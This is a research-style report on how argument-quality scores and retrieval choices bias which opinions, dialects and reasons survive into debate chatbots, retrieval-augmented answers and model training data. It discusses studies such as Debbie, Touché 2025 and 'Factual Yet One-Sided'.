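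An article's subject affected its score much more than where it came from. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5. The score was a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as high as those from reliable ones, and the scores of 12,100 English test essays had only a 0.12 correlation with the examiners' marks.

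For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's occupation, interests and location from that page where possible. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Topic again had a strong effect. A version of the GPT-3 filter, set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. When set to keep only the top 10%, it kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents.

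Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower on all five filters that measured resemblance to trusted text. But not all the results favoured the powerful. Organisations did worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. One set of simple rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. A country's wealth also had no significant link to its pages' scores.

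A filter can also exclude people before anyone measures quality. Developers usually begin by removing pages that aren't in English, and one common language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained many foreign names.

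### Filters and African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test by dialect. It compares how 16 filters, including language detectors, toxicity detectors and quality classifiers, score web documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety usual on Wikipedia. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average, and so were more likely to remove them.

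That result is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. The documents in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, and many filters score short documents lower. The researchers also found the documents with a classifier that makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked its choices in another web collection. Even among texts it gave a probability of at least 0.9, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the mistaken choices were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should remove.

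In a second experiment, the researchers used sources that other linguists had collected. Most filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than song lyrics or tweets. There was no matching set of conversations in White Mainstream English, so the experiment shows that the type of text affects the scores, but not what effect the dialect has. A more convincing test would have people write the same arguments in both dialects, at the same length, and compare the scores.

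### Do these findings apply to argument scores?

A group that argues in short messages is likely to lose more of its text under either the Santa Cruz model or the web filters, because both favour longer text. Topic words may have a similar effect. In a thread about executions, somebody who writes "it never stopped anyone" will score lower than somebody who writes "the death penalty doesn't deter murder".

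The effects of wealth and place seen in web filters are harder to extend to argument scores. Most of the web filters compare whole pages with a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, so an article about a village fair may score low only because Wikipedia has little text like it. In the argument datasets, everybody writes about the same few issues, and people score individual sentences or short arguments.

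Whose arguments are left out also depends on the question that raters answer. IBM's raters seem to have been stricter about grammar than the Santa Cruz raters, so IBM's question probably filters out more arguments from people who write in a non-standard dialect or in their second language. The scoring model could add its own bias, even if the raters had none.

### Do people give their own side higher scores?

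Toledo and colleagues expected raters' opinions to influence their judgement, which is why they only paired arguments on the same side of a topic.

The precaution was justified. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports three experiments in which people said how strongly they believed various claims and rated an argument for each one. Some of the arguments were good summaries from an educational website that covers both sides. Others were poor, for instance because they contradicted themselves or simply appealed to an authority. People rated the good arguments higher, but their belief in the claim had a larger effect, about three times as large in the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. The researchers suspected that stating a belief first might prompt people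 to use it, so in the second experiment they had half of the participants rate the arguments first, which made no apparent difference.

The effect seems to be stronger on issues that people already care about. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis* (2026) describes how Americans judged the arguments in two Supreme Court decisions. In Dobbs, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, 57% of the conservatives and 12% of the liberals found the argument very or extremely strong. In Loper, a less familiar case about how far judges should defer to government agencies, the figures were 39% and 27%. The issues in online debate corpora, such as abortion and gun control, are more like the one in Dobbs.

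*The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* offers a Bayesian model in which favouring arguments for your own side is rational under certain conditions. For example, if somebody presents a neat proof that 1 equals 2, you should assume that it contains an error, even if you can't find it. Similarly, a person who has good evidence against a claim can reasonably be suspicious of an argument for it. But this defence only covers a person who is deciding what to believe. If a builder averages ratings made this way, the resulting filter partly measures how popular a conclusion is among the raters.

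How much this favours one side depends on the mix of raters. Suppose that raters would recommend 80% of the arguments on their own side and 60% of equally good arguments on the other side. If 70% of them support gun control, the average scores are:

- arguments for gun control: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74
- arguments against gun control: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66

That gap of 0.08 is larger than the 0.05 in the earlier illustration, and it comes entirely from the mix of raters. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, both sides' arguments would average 0.70. A builder who can't recruit a balanced group can average the supporters' ratings and the opponents' ratings separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages, which also gives 0.70 for both sides. This requires asking the raters for their views, which few dataset makers have done.

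Comparing how supporters and opponents rate the same arguments is a better check for this bias than comparing the two sides' average scores, because a gap in the averages could simply mean that one side wrote better arguments. The bias may affect the clarity slider less than a question about whether to recommend an argument, since a reader can easily understand a sentence they disagree with. That is a plausible guess, but the experiments above didn't ask people about clarity.

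### Do language models favour a side?

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar bias in language models, even when they told the models to judge only the rhetoric. All 15 models they tested on a set of 27,756 arguments showed it. In the worst case, the model's belief alone moved the score by 3.4 points on a seven-point scale. Zahraei and colleagues write that a bare assertion could score 6 or 7 for persuasiveness if it matched what a model had learned to believe, while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

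Biases like this are harder to average out in models than in people. The preferences of ten human raters with different politics will partly cancel out, but ten runs of one model share the same biases. Adding other models helps only if their biases differ. It is safer to rank the arguments on each side separately and keep, say, the top fifth of each. That removes any overall advantage for one side, but the model may still give lower scores to particular reasons within a side.

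One debate experiment appears to show the opposite bias. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated 145 moral and opinion questions. The researchers first put each question to the models several times and in different words, and treated a consistent answer as a model's prior belief. Each model later argued for both answers. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat then compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its prior belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often judged the one against the belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence.

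The researchers measured the beliefs of the models that wrote the arguments but not those of GPT-5-chat, so we can't tell from the result whether GPT-5-chat favoured arguments it agreed with. The result may reflect a difference in the writing, since the models attacked their opponent more when they argued against their own belief.

A different judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners of the debates, and the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. This may be because the judge often shared their view. When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time. If the judge and the debaters mostly agreed on the answers, the debaters would have won more often when defending their own beliefs, however well they argued. A filter that kept the winning arguments would therefore tend to favor the models'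 beliefs, while one that kept the clearest arguments from the same debates would tend to favor the opposing views. The experiment had no human judges, so it is unclear whether people would show the same split.

### Emotional wording

If raters penalised emotional language, a filter would remove more text from people who are personally affected by an issue. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether emotion changes which of two arguments people find more convincing. They used 250 pairs of English and German arguments. Both arguments in a pair were on the same side, but one was more emotional. They had GPT-4o make the emotional argument calmer and the calm one more emotional, while keeping the content the same. Five people then judged which argument was more convincing in each version of the pair.

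Emotion left between 54% and 62% of the judgements unchanged, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary speeches, it helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a set of German arguments on topics such as health and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. The researchers suggest that these topics call for factual evidence.

Emotion made the debate portal arguments more convincing as often as it made them less convincing, in about 18% of cases each. Judgements of convincingness are noisy, and people who changed their minds at random would produce the same pattern. So there is no sign that raters penalise emotional writing in these arguments overall, at least when they judge how convincing it is.

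Language models responded to emotion much as people did on average. In most of the 11 models that Chen and Eger tested, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, though the models matched people poorly on individual arguments. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, two of the models marked emotional arguments down more often than up. A builder who writes "watch out for fallacies" in a scoring prompt may therefore remove emotional arguments without intending to.

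### Personal stories

No study seems to have measured how argument quality scores treat personal stories, but results from the web filters give some hints. Gururangan and colleagues scored English test essays that answered eight questions. Essays on whether advertising oversells products scored about 69 percentage points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to bring out personal experiences. Most of that gap may come from the subject, since news and reference works cover advertising more often than group holidays. The penalty for "I", "we" and "you" in the school newspapers was much smaller, in a comparison that controlled for topic and length.

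Filters that score one sentence at a time also handle stories badly. Suppose somebody writes: "My brother bought a pistol after his divorce. He had never owned one before. Three weeks later he was dead." The sentences make a strong case about guns and suicide when read together, but none of them states an argument about gun control by itself, and a reader who saw only the last one wouldn't know that a gun was involved. On the Santa Cruz task, all three would probably have scored close to 0. The builder would have to score the whole post to keep the story, because setting a threshold for each group or reserving a place for every speaker would still mean choosing single sentences.

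## What changes when a system retrieves its arguments from the selected text?

Selection affects Debbie most directly, because the chatbot repeats stored forum sentences word for word. Rakshit and colleagues gave it sentences for and against the death penalty, gun control and gay marriage. The user picks a topic and a side, and Debbie takes the other side.

For the death penalty, the researchers used 2,000 sentence pairs that people had already labelled. For each of the other two topics, they kept the 250 highest-scoring arguments, out of 174,405 for gay marriage and 258,763 for gun control. That is roughly one sentence in 700 and one in 1,000, a much stricter selection than the 0.55 threshold. The two totals are about three times the number of sentences that Misra and colleagues reported for the same topics, and the Debbie paper doesn't explain the difference.

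If one gun control sentence in every 1,000 mentions children who find a gun at home, the corpus holds about 259 such sentences. Even if they score as well as the rest, there is a 78% chance that none makes the top 250, in which case Debbie can never raise the point.

### How Debbie picks a reply

Debbie answers with the stored sentence most similar to what the user wrote. An existing tool scores the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1, based on how closely their words are related. Comparing the user's sentence with every stored one took about a minute, so the researchers sorted each side's sentences into 15 clusters and chose the most typical sentence in each as its head. Debbie then works in three steps:

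1. It compares the user's sentence with the 15 heads and picks the closest cluster.
2. It compares the user's sentence with every sentence in that cluster.
3. It replies with the most similar one that it hasn't yet used in the chat.

This cut the average wait to between 3 and 25 seconds, depending on the topic and side. A variant that skips some of the heads was usually slightly faster. The researchers measured these times with three test sentences per side of each topic. The paper mentions a test of whether the replies were appropriate but reports no results other than the times.

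When the system chooses replies by similarity, the user largely decides which facet comes up. In the sample chat, a user asks why taxpayers should pay to keep criminals alive, and Debbie answers that the cost shouldn't decide whether we execute someone. That is a good reply, but if the filter had dropped every sentence about cost, Debbie would have picked whichever remaining sentence shared the most vocabulary with the question, perhaps one about criminals in general. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity tool is known to work poorly on arguments.

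Another reply in the chat shows that even a strict selection can include unclear sentences. The user says that some criminals deserve to die, and Debbie's answer begins "He has his reasons", where "He" presumably means God, whom nobody had mentioned.

The selection also affects Debbie's style. When the researchers tried the chatbot, they noticed that users often typed things like "You're just wrong" or "I don't think so", and that a complete, self-contained argument sounded unnatural in reply. A person might have answered with a short retort, but the filter had removed those. Rakshit and colleagues planned to detect users' short remarks and respond to them differently. A builder could do that with a second pool of short replies, chosen for how well they fit a conversation instead of how clear they are without context.

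### A case where a crude filter helps

A system needs a search engine to find candidate arguments in larger collections, and filtering can improve the search. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, searched 382,545 arguments from args.me for answers to 49 questions. They compared BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, with five neural models designed to match meaning.

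The neural models often returned texts with a relevant title but nothing useful in the body. For the question of whether social security should be privatised, one model's top result was a text whose entire body was "Pass". Irrelevant texts of at most 20 words made up 52% of the worst model's top ten results, compared with 0.8% of BM25's. Thakur and colleagues removed texts shorter than 20 words and had people judge results that earlier assessors hadn't seen. Together these changes raised the neural models' scores by up to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but BM25 still did best.

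A 20-word minimum suits args.me because its entries are usually whole contributions to a debate, and very short ones tend to be empty. The same minimum would be far too strict for single sentences from a forum.

### How closely do language models keep to the retrieved arguments?

A language model that writes its own reply can use the retrieved arguments, ignore them or add to them. Touché, a yearly series of research competitions on argumentation, measured this in a 2025 contest. Teams built systems that draw on a collection of about 300,000 arguments to argue against a simulated user for up to five turns (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*).

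For each argument, the collection lists a claim it supports and a claim it attacks. In an example on slides from Touché (2025), the attacked claim is that pineapple belongs on pizza, and the argument is that the topping insults the dish's Italian origins. This lets a system search for arguments against whatever the user has just said. The organisers' baseline finds the argument whose attacked claim best matches the user's words and returns it unchanged.

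The organisers scored each reply as passing or failing on four criteria, which they adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. The table shows the pass rates for the baseline and four of the seven systems that used language models.

| System | Quantity: makes an argument, with at most one attack and one defence | Quality: follows from the retrieved arguments | Relation: fits the conversation and opposes the user | Manner: clear and precise |
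|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (copies an argument) | 35 | 100 | 32 | 80 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 95 | 17 | 82 | 84 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 26 | 74 | 67 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 41 | 31 | 87 | 9 |
| Meta's Llama 3 (8B) | 70 | 2 | 86 | 59 |

The models were far better than the baseline at opposing the user, but at most 31% of any model's replies passed on Quality. The name is misleading, because a reply fails if it makes a point that none of the retrieved arguments supports, even if the reply is true, well reasoned and persuasive. The baseline passes every time because it copies its reply from the collection.

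GPT-4.1 won the contest with a prompt by a team from Georgia Tech. The prompt supplied ten retrieved arguments and told the model to base its reply "strictly on the given evidence" (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025, *DS@GT at Touché*). Even so, 83% of its replies failed. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail a reply, so this rate doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence. The models also had more room to add such a claim, since their replies averaged between 44 and 57 words in a small test by the team, compared with 23 for the baseline.

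Some replies may have failed for other reasons. A follow-up paper, *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026), describes a debate on the claim that the Earth is not flat. The simulated user argued that the Earth is round, and GPT-4.1 was supposed to disagree. It replied that photos from space might not be enough, but that navigation and the stars confirm the Earth's shape. The annotators failed this reply on all four criteria because it took the user's side. Taking the user's side is a good reason to fail it on Relation, but has no bearing on whether the reply follows from the retrieved arguments.

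The organisers also write that they scored the systems with whichever automatic judge agreed best with human experts, but no judge agreed well on Quality. Even so, a bad judge probably doesn't explain the low scores. A judge that passed every reply would have matched the reference labels on Quality 24% of the time, which means that 24% of the replies passed in those labels. The eight systems' scores also average 24%.

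The Georgia Tech team used six language models as judges. The models agreed closely with one another but poorly with the official Quality labels, and the team's prompt may be one reason. The team told the judges to look for logical, credible and well-supported reasoning, and showed them the issue, the user's argument and the reply. It didn't show them the retrieved arguments, so they couldn't tell whether the reply followed from those arguments.

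Filtering the collection therefore affects GPT-4.1's replies much less than the baseline's. Newer models may keep closer to their sources, but *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) lists no debating task, so there are no comparable scores for them. More planning may also help. *R-Debater* (Li and Li, 2025) describes a system that retrieves past debate moves and evidence from a store of 1,000 items and plans each turn around them. The system scored higher than strong language models on 32 held-out debates, and 20 experienced debaters judged that it was consistent and used evidence well.

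### Do supplied arguments change a model's stated position?

Debbie has a fixed side, but a model that answers a question freely can take either one. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested how much one argument changes such a model's position. GPT-4 wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Four models rated their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with and without an argument in the prompt. Kaur ran each condition ten times with different wordings.

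| Model | No argument | Argument against | Argument for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Command R | −0.38 | −1.04 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | −0.53 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.79 |

Every model agreed more with the statements after reading an argument for them than after reading one against them, by 0.50 to 1.43 points. But a supporting argument hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's agreement, and Llama 3.2 agreed slightly more after an opposing argument than after none. When Kaur gave the argument only after the model had stated a position, Llama shifted toward the argument's side both times. Positions on some statements barely changed, such as those on the claim that "our race" has many superior qualities.

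If better arguments have more influence, a quality filter that leaves one side with stronger arguments could move a model towards that side, even when it keeps equal numbers from both. Kaur repeated the test with IBM's scored arguments and reports that their strength affected how often models moved in the argument's direction. The paper gives no figures for this effect, so we can't tell whether an argument scored 0.9 moves a model much more than one scored 0.6.

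### When one side has more of the documents

Real systems usually supply several documents at once, often from both sides. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (October 2026), Yang, Dong and colleagues studied how the mix affects the answer. They used 210 controversial questions on 42 topics, and a collection with almost equal numbers of documents for and against (738 and 740). They then made versions of the collection with two to seven extra documents per topic on one side. The extra documents were one-sided but accurate. Two people checked 252 of the 588 extra documents and found that the sources supported every verifiable claim.

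For each question, a search model retrieved documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a short answer from the top five. A second model, GPT-5-mini, labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. For example, if 50% of answers support, 13% oppose and the rest are neutral, the average is 0.50 − 0.13 = +0.37. With no extra documents, the measured average was +0.04.

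The next table shows the averages for each share of extra documents among a topic's supporting and opposing documents. The "balanced" columns show the averages after the researchers replaced the top five documents with two supporting, two opposing and one neutral.

| Share of extra documents | Extra supporting: top five | Extra supporting: balanced | Extra opposing: top five | Extra opposing: balanced |
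|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | +0.09 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.23 | +0.05 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | +0.15 | −0.33 | +0.04 |

The answers leaned further towards the side with more documents each time its share increased. Yang and colleagues tested four other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) at the highest share only. With extra supporting documents, these models' answers averaged between +0.32 and +0.50. With extra opposing documents, the averages were between −0.31 and −0.42 for three of the models but only −0.10 for Gemma 4.

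These shifts are large for a modest change in the collection. One reason is that the search step returned the extra documents more often than their share of the collection would predict. At the highest share, they made up 18.9% of the for-and-against documents on a topic, but on average 35% of the five documents Claude received when they were supporting (1.7 documents) and 28% when they were opposing (1.4 documents). The extra documents, which a model had written, were all between 45 and 82 words long, while the human-written ones ranged from almost nothing to 361 words. Their narrower range of lengths may have made them easier to match to a question.

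A quality filter can produce the same imbalance by removing documents. If a topic has 15 documents on each side, adding seven to one side makes the split 22 to 15, or 59% to 41%. Removing five from the other side instead leaves 15 to 10, or 60% to 40%. In the earlier illustration, where the average scores of two groups differed by only 0.05, a threshold of 0.75 also left a split of 59% to 41%. Nobody has tested this directly, but filtering would probably shift the answers less than the extra documents did, because the documents that remain have no particular advantage in the search.

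### How well does balancing the documents work?

To balance the documents, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to label each one as supporting, opposing or neutral. For each question, the program takes the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one from the first 20 results. If one kind is missing, it searches down to the fiftieth result.

This removed most of the lean. The researchers also tried warning the model that the documents might be unbalanced and telling it to weigh the best evidence on each side. At the highest share, this instruction alone only reduced the lean from +0.37 to +0.26 and from −0.33 to −0.29. Combined with balancing, it brought both averages to +0.02 and left the other four models within about 0.06 of zero. The choice of documents had a larger effect than the warning, probably because a warning can't supply the missing side's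 arguments.

Balancing didn't seem to make the answers worse. On the collection with no extra documents, GPT-5.4's average rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two people who rated a sample of 50 pairs also preferred the coverage of the balanced answers. Ratings for accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed.

The method depends on correct labels. The labelling model labelled 90% of the extra documents correctly, but its mistakes can leave a set badly unbalanced. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting. The model seems to have labelled them as opposing because of their negative wording. The supposedly balanced set therefore had four supporting documents, one neutral and none opposing. Writers in online debates often make their case by attacking an alternative,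 so forum text would probably cause more errors like this.

Balanced documents don't guarantee neutral answers either, because the model may have a lean of its own. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured this with questions that had one liberal and one conservative answer, on a scale from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative). The model read one document and chose an answer. The results roughly followed a straight line:

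lean of the answers = s × lean of the documents + a

Here s is how strongly the model follows the documents, and a is the lean that remains when the documents are evenly split. If s is 0.5 and a is −0.2, the documents have to lean +0.4 (70% conservative and 30% liberal) for the answers to come out at zero. Kim and colleagues found that the smallest Llama model they tested needed a lean of 0.40 and the largest only 0.04, although both gave mostly liberal answers without documents.

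Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the test to several documents at once. Their collection of political statements was exactly balanced, but with five documents per question, the answers of four small models still leaned liberal by 0.14 to 0.42. Llama and Gemma also relied more on the first documents, so a balanced set that opens with both supporting documents could still favour the supporting side.

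Balancing appears to work better in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in these studies, perhaps because the models there could write a neutral answer, while these studies forced a choice between two. Supplying 70% conservative documents to correct a lean would also be odd, because the totals might come out even but a user who reads the sources would see mostly one side.

### Different reasons can all support the same side

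Yang and colleagues also tested maximal marginal relevance, the rule that picks documents unlike those already chosen. With extra opposing documents, answers based on its selection averaged −0.15, compared with +0.04 for the balanced set. With extra supporting documents, the averages were +0.20 and +0.15, too close to say which method did better.

The rule let in slightly fewer of the extra opposing documents than balancing did, 0.90 per question compared with 0.99. It still did worse because it doesn't control which side the other documents take. Five documents on gun control could cover topics as varied as suicide, mass shootings, domestic violence, accidents involving children, and stolen weapons, and still all argue for stricter laws.

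Balancing the sides can still leave an answer with only one facet of the debate. Two documents might claim that gun laws disarm criminals, two might claim that criminals ignore gun laws, and a neutral one might describe the dispute. An answer based on these five would probably discuss only the effect on criminals. Applying maximal marginal relevance within each side's quota would vary the facets as well as balance the sides, but only if the filter leaves enough text, because no later step can add a facet that the filter has removed.

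### Measuring fairness between sides in a ranked list

A search engine such as args.me shows its results in order, and people pay most attention to the first few. A fairness measure for ranked results therefore has to consider where each side appears as well as how often. Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, adapted several such measures to arguments. The simplest checks one side's share after each of the top five results:

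unfairness = sum over positions i of |share in the top i − share among all relevant arguments| ÷ log₂(i + 1)

The division gives earlier positions more weight. Suppose that 20 arguments are relevant to a question, 12 for and 8 against, so the side against has a share of 0.4. A system ranks its top five as for, for, against, for, against:

| Position | Side | Share against so far | Difference from 0.4 | Weight | Contribution |
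|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| 2 | For | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.252 |
| 3 | Against | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| 4 | For | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.065 |
| 5 | Against | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.000 |

The total is 0.75. Swapping the second result with the third, and the fourth with the fifth, makes the sides alternate and lowers the total to 0.54, although the user sees the same five arguments. Five arguments for the proposal and none against would give a total of 1.18. The researchers rescale the totals so that 0 is the fairest result and 1 the least fair.

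One study applied three fairness measures to 21 systems from the 2020 Touché contest, which had ranked arguments from args.me by relevance and quality. The results typically favoured one side. The most relevant results weren't always the fairest, and a system's relevance ranking was a poor predictor of its fairness rankings (rank correlations between −0.08 and −0.27, none statistically significant). The three measures often gave conflicting results, so anyone who reports that a system is fair should name the measure used.

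All three measures use each side's share of the relevant arguments as the target so, oddly, a list can leave out a small side completely and still get a low unfairness score. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues tried every possible top five for a topic on which 80% of the relevant arguments were on one side. One of the measures gave an unfairness score of 0.15 to a list with no arguments from the smaller side, and 1.00 to a list with arguments only from that side.

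The same feature can hide the effect of a quality filter. Suppose a filter reduces the 12 arguments for and 8 against in the worked example to 9 for and 1 against. If an evaluator recalculates the target from the filtered collection, the target falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the unfairness of a list with five arguments for and none against falls from 1.18 to 0.29. The list appears much fairer only because the filter removed most of the opposing arguments that the list omits. Evaluators who want to include the filter's effect should calculate the target from the unfiltered text.

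### When is an equal split a distortion?

A system has good reason to draw equally from both sides on questions about values, such as whether the state should ever execute people. It could instead match each side's share of the collection, but those shares partly reflect who posts the most. If three quarters of a forum's arguments oppose gun control, that doesn't make the case against it three times as strong.

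Retrieving equal numbers of documents for and against a claim can mislead when the question is factual. A system that had to supply two documents for a flat Earth and two against would make a settled question look open. The Touché contest had a similar problem, since it penalised GPT-4.1 for failing to dispute that the Earth is round. The penalty is reasonable in a debating exercise, where everybody knows the system must disagree, but disputing such a fact would be harmful in a system that people consult for answers.

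Many debates mix questions of value with questions of fact. Whether to keep the death penalty is partly a question of values, but whether it deters murder is a question of fact. A system's builder could balance the sides on questions of value and choose documents on questions of fact by the strength of their evidence. Argument quality scores are little help in judging that evidence, since a false sentence can score highly.

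Quotas can also force weak documents into an answer. If the best opposing document is only the fortieth result, a system that has to fill its quota will still use it, and the opposing case will look weaker than it is or go off topic. Yang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing questions on which both sides have real support. Zhao and colleagues write that equal numbers of answers were a suitable target for their questions, which they designed to favour neither side, but not for questions in general.

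Some debates have more than two sides. A person who would allow executions only for mass murder, or only after a second trial, doesn't fit "for" or "against" very well. A classifier with three labels might label that position neutral, and the system would then have to choose between it and encyclopedia entries for the single neutral place.

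## What changes when a model is trained on the selected text?

Anyone can trace one of Debbie's replies to a stored sentence that passed the filter, but a trained language model has no stored replies to check. To find out how a quality filter affects a model, researchers would have to train copies of the model on differently filtered text and compare them. Nobody appears to have published that experiment with argument quality scores, although several studies cover parts of it.

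### The missing experiment

Researchers could take one large debate corpus and make an unfiltered version and others filtered at quality-score thresholds of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.9. They would train a copy of the same model on each version, then ask every copy the same open questions, hundreds of times each, on topics such as gun control and the death penalty. They would label the answers as for, against or neutral to measure each copy's opinions, and match them to a list of facets to count the different reasons it gives on each side. To compare style, they would measure features such as slang, questions and sentence length.

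Each filtered version needs to be compared with a random sample of the same length, because filtering also reduces the amount of text. If a threshold of 0.9 leaves only a twentieth of the sentences, a copy of the model may change less simply because it had less to learn from, and Mohri and colleagues found that large models can benefit even from poor text. Suppose the copy trained on the unfiltered corpus supports gun control in 50% of its answers, and the copy trained on the strictest version does so in 62%. If a copy trained on an equally small random sample reaches 58%, because the model already leaned that way and had little text to change it, only four of the twelve points come from the filter's choice of sentences. A further version with equal numbers of sentences from both sides would show whether the model's answers still shift when the filter can't change the balance between sides.

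The Santa Cruz sentences are probably too few for this kind of training. The 159,169 sentences that Misra and colleagues scored would total about 3 million tokens before any filtering, assuming about 20 tokens each. Elbouanani and colleagues used about 165 million tokens to train each version of Qwen3-8B in their comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia. The full Debate.org or args.me collection would be a better starting point.

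The experiment would also have to be repeated for pretraining, because filtering the text a model first learns from may not have the same effect as further training a finished model. Nobody appears to have removed low-scoring arguments from a pretraining collection and trained a model from scratch on the rest.

### Changing the source instead of the threshold

The Wikipedia and Grokipedia experiment is the closest to the missing experiment because it changed only the text and kept the model, topics and test the same. It also included a larger model and the original versions of both models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each version accepted arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones.

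| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Both original models already favoured left-leaning users, and training on the Wikipedia text, if anything, narrowed this gap. A single training pass on Grokipedia's text removed it almost entirely.

A quality filter would probably have a smaller effect, because a filtered corpus is part of the unfiltered one and the two may share most of their sentences, whereas Wikipedia and Grokipedia are different texts about the same subjects. The experiment also measured which users a model agrees with, not the opinions it volunteers or the reasons it gives for them.

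### Political opinions in training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the opinions in models' training text with the opinions the models express. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which have public training data, and chose them because their training collections barely overlap.

The largest collection takes up about four terabytes, so the researchers drew random samples: 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, and 200,000 from most of the others. They excluded the code and mathematics sections and any documents that weren't in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When the two disagreed, the researchers used Gemma's label. "Neutral" covered both balanced political writing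 and text with no politics in it, such as recipes.

| Collection | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | First stage of post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
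| Preference pairs | Second stage of post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.28. The true imbalance could be larger, because the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones when tested on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled.

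The models also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Their error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since they labelled at least 93% of the documents in every collection neutral. But with so many neutral documents, even a small error rate could account for a large share of those labelled political. Ceron and colleagues also tested the labels on web documents, but only on left-leaning and right-leaning ones, so the test can't show how often neutral pages got a political label.

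A check based on web addresses supports the same conclusion. Left-leaning news outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, compared with 0.20% from right-leaning outlets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the list used for the check had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones.

To compare the data with the models, the researchers needed a score for each of eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. GPT-5.4 mini labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy, and the score for a collection is:

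stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

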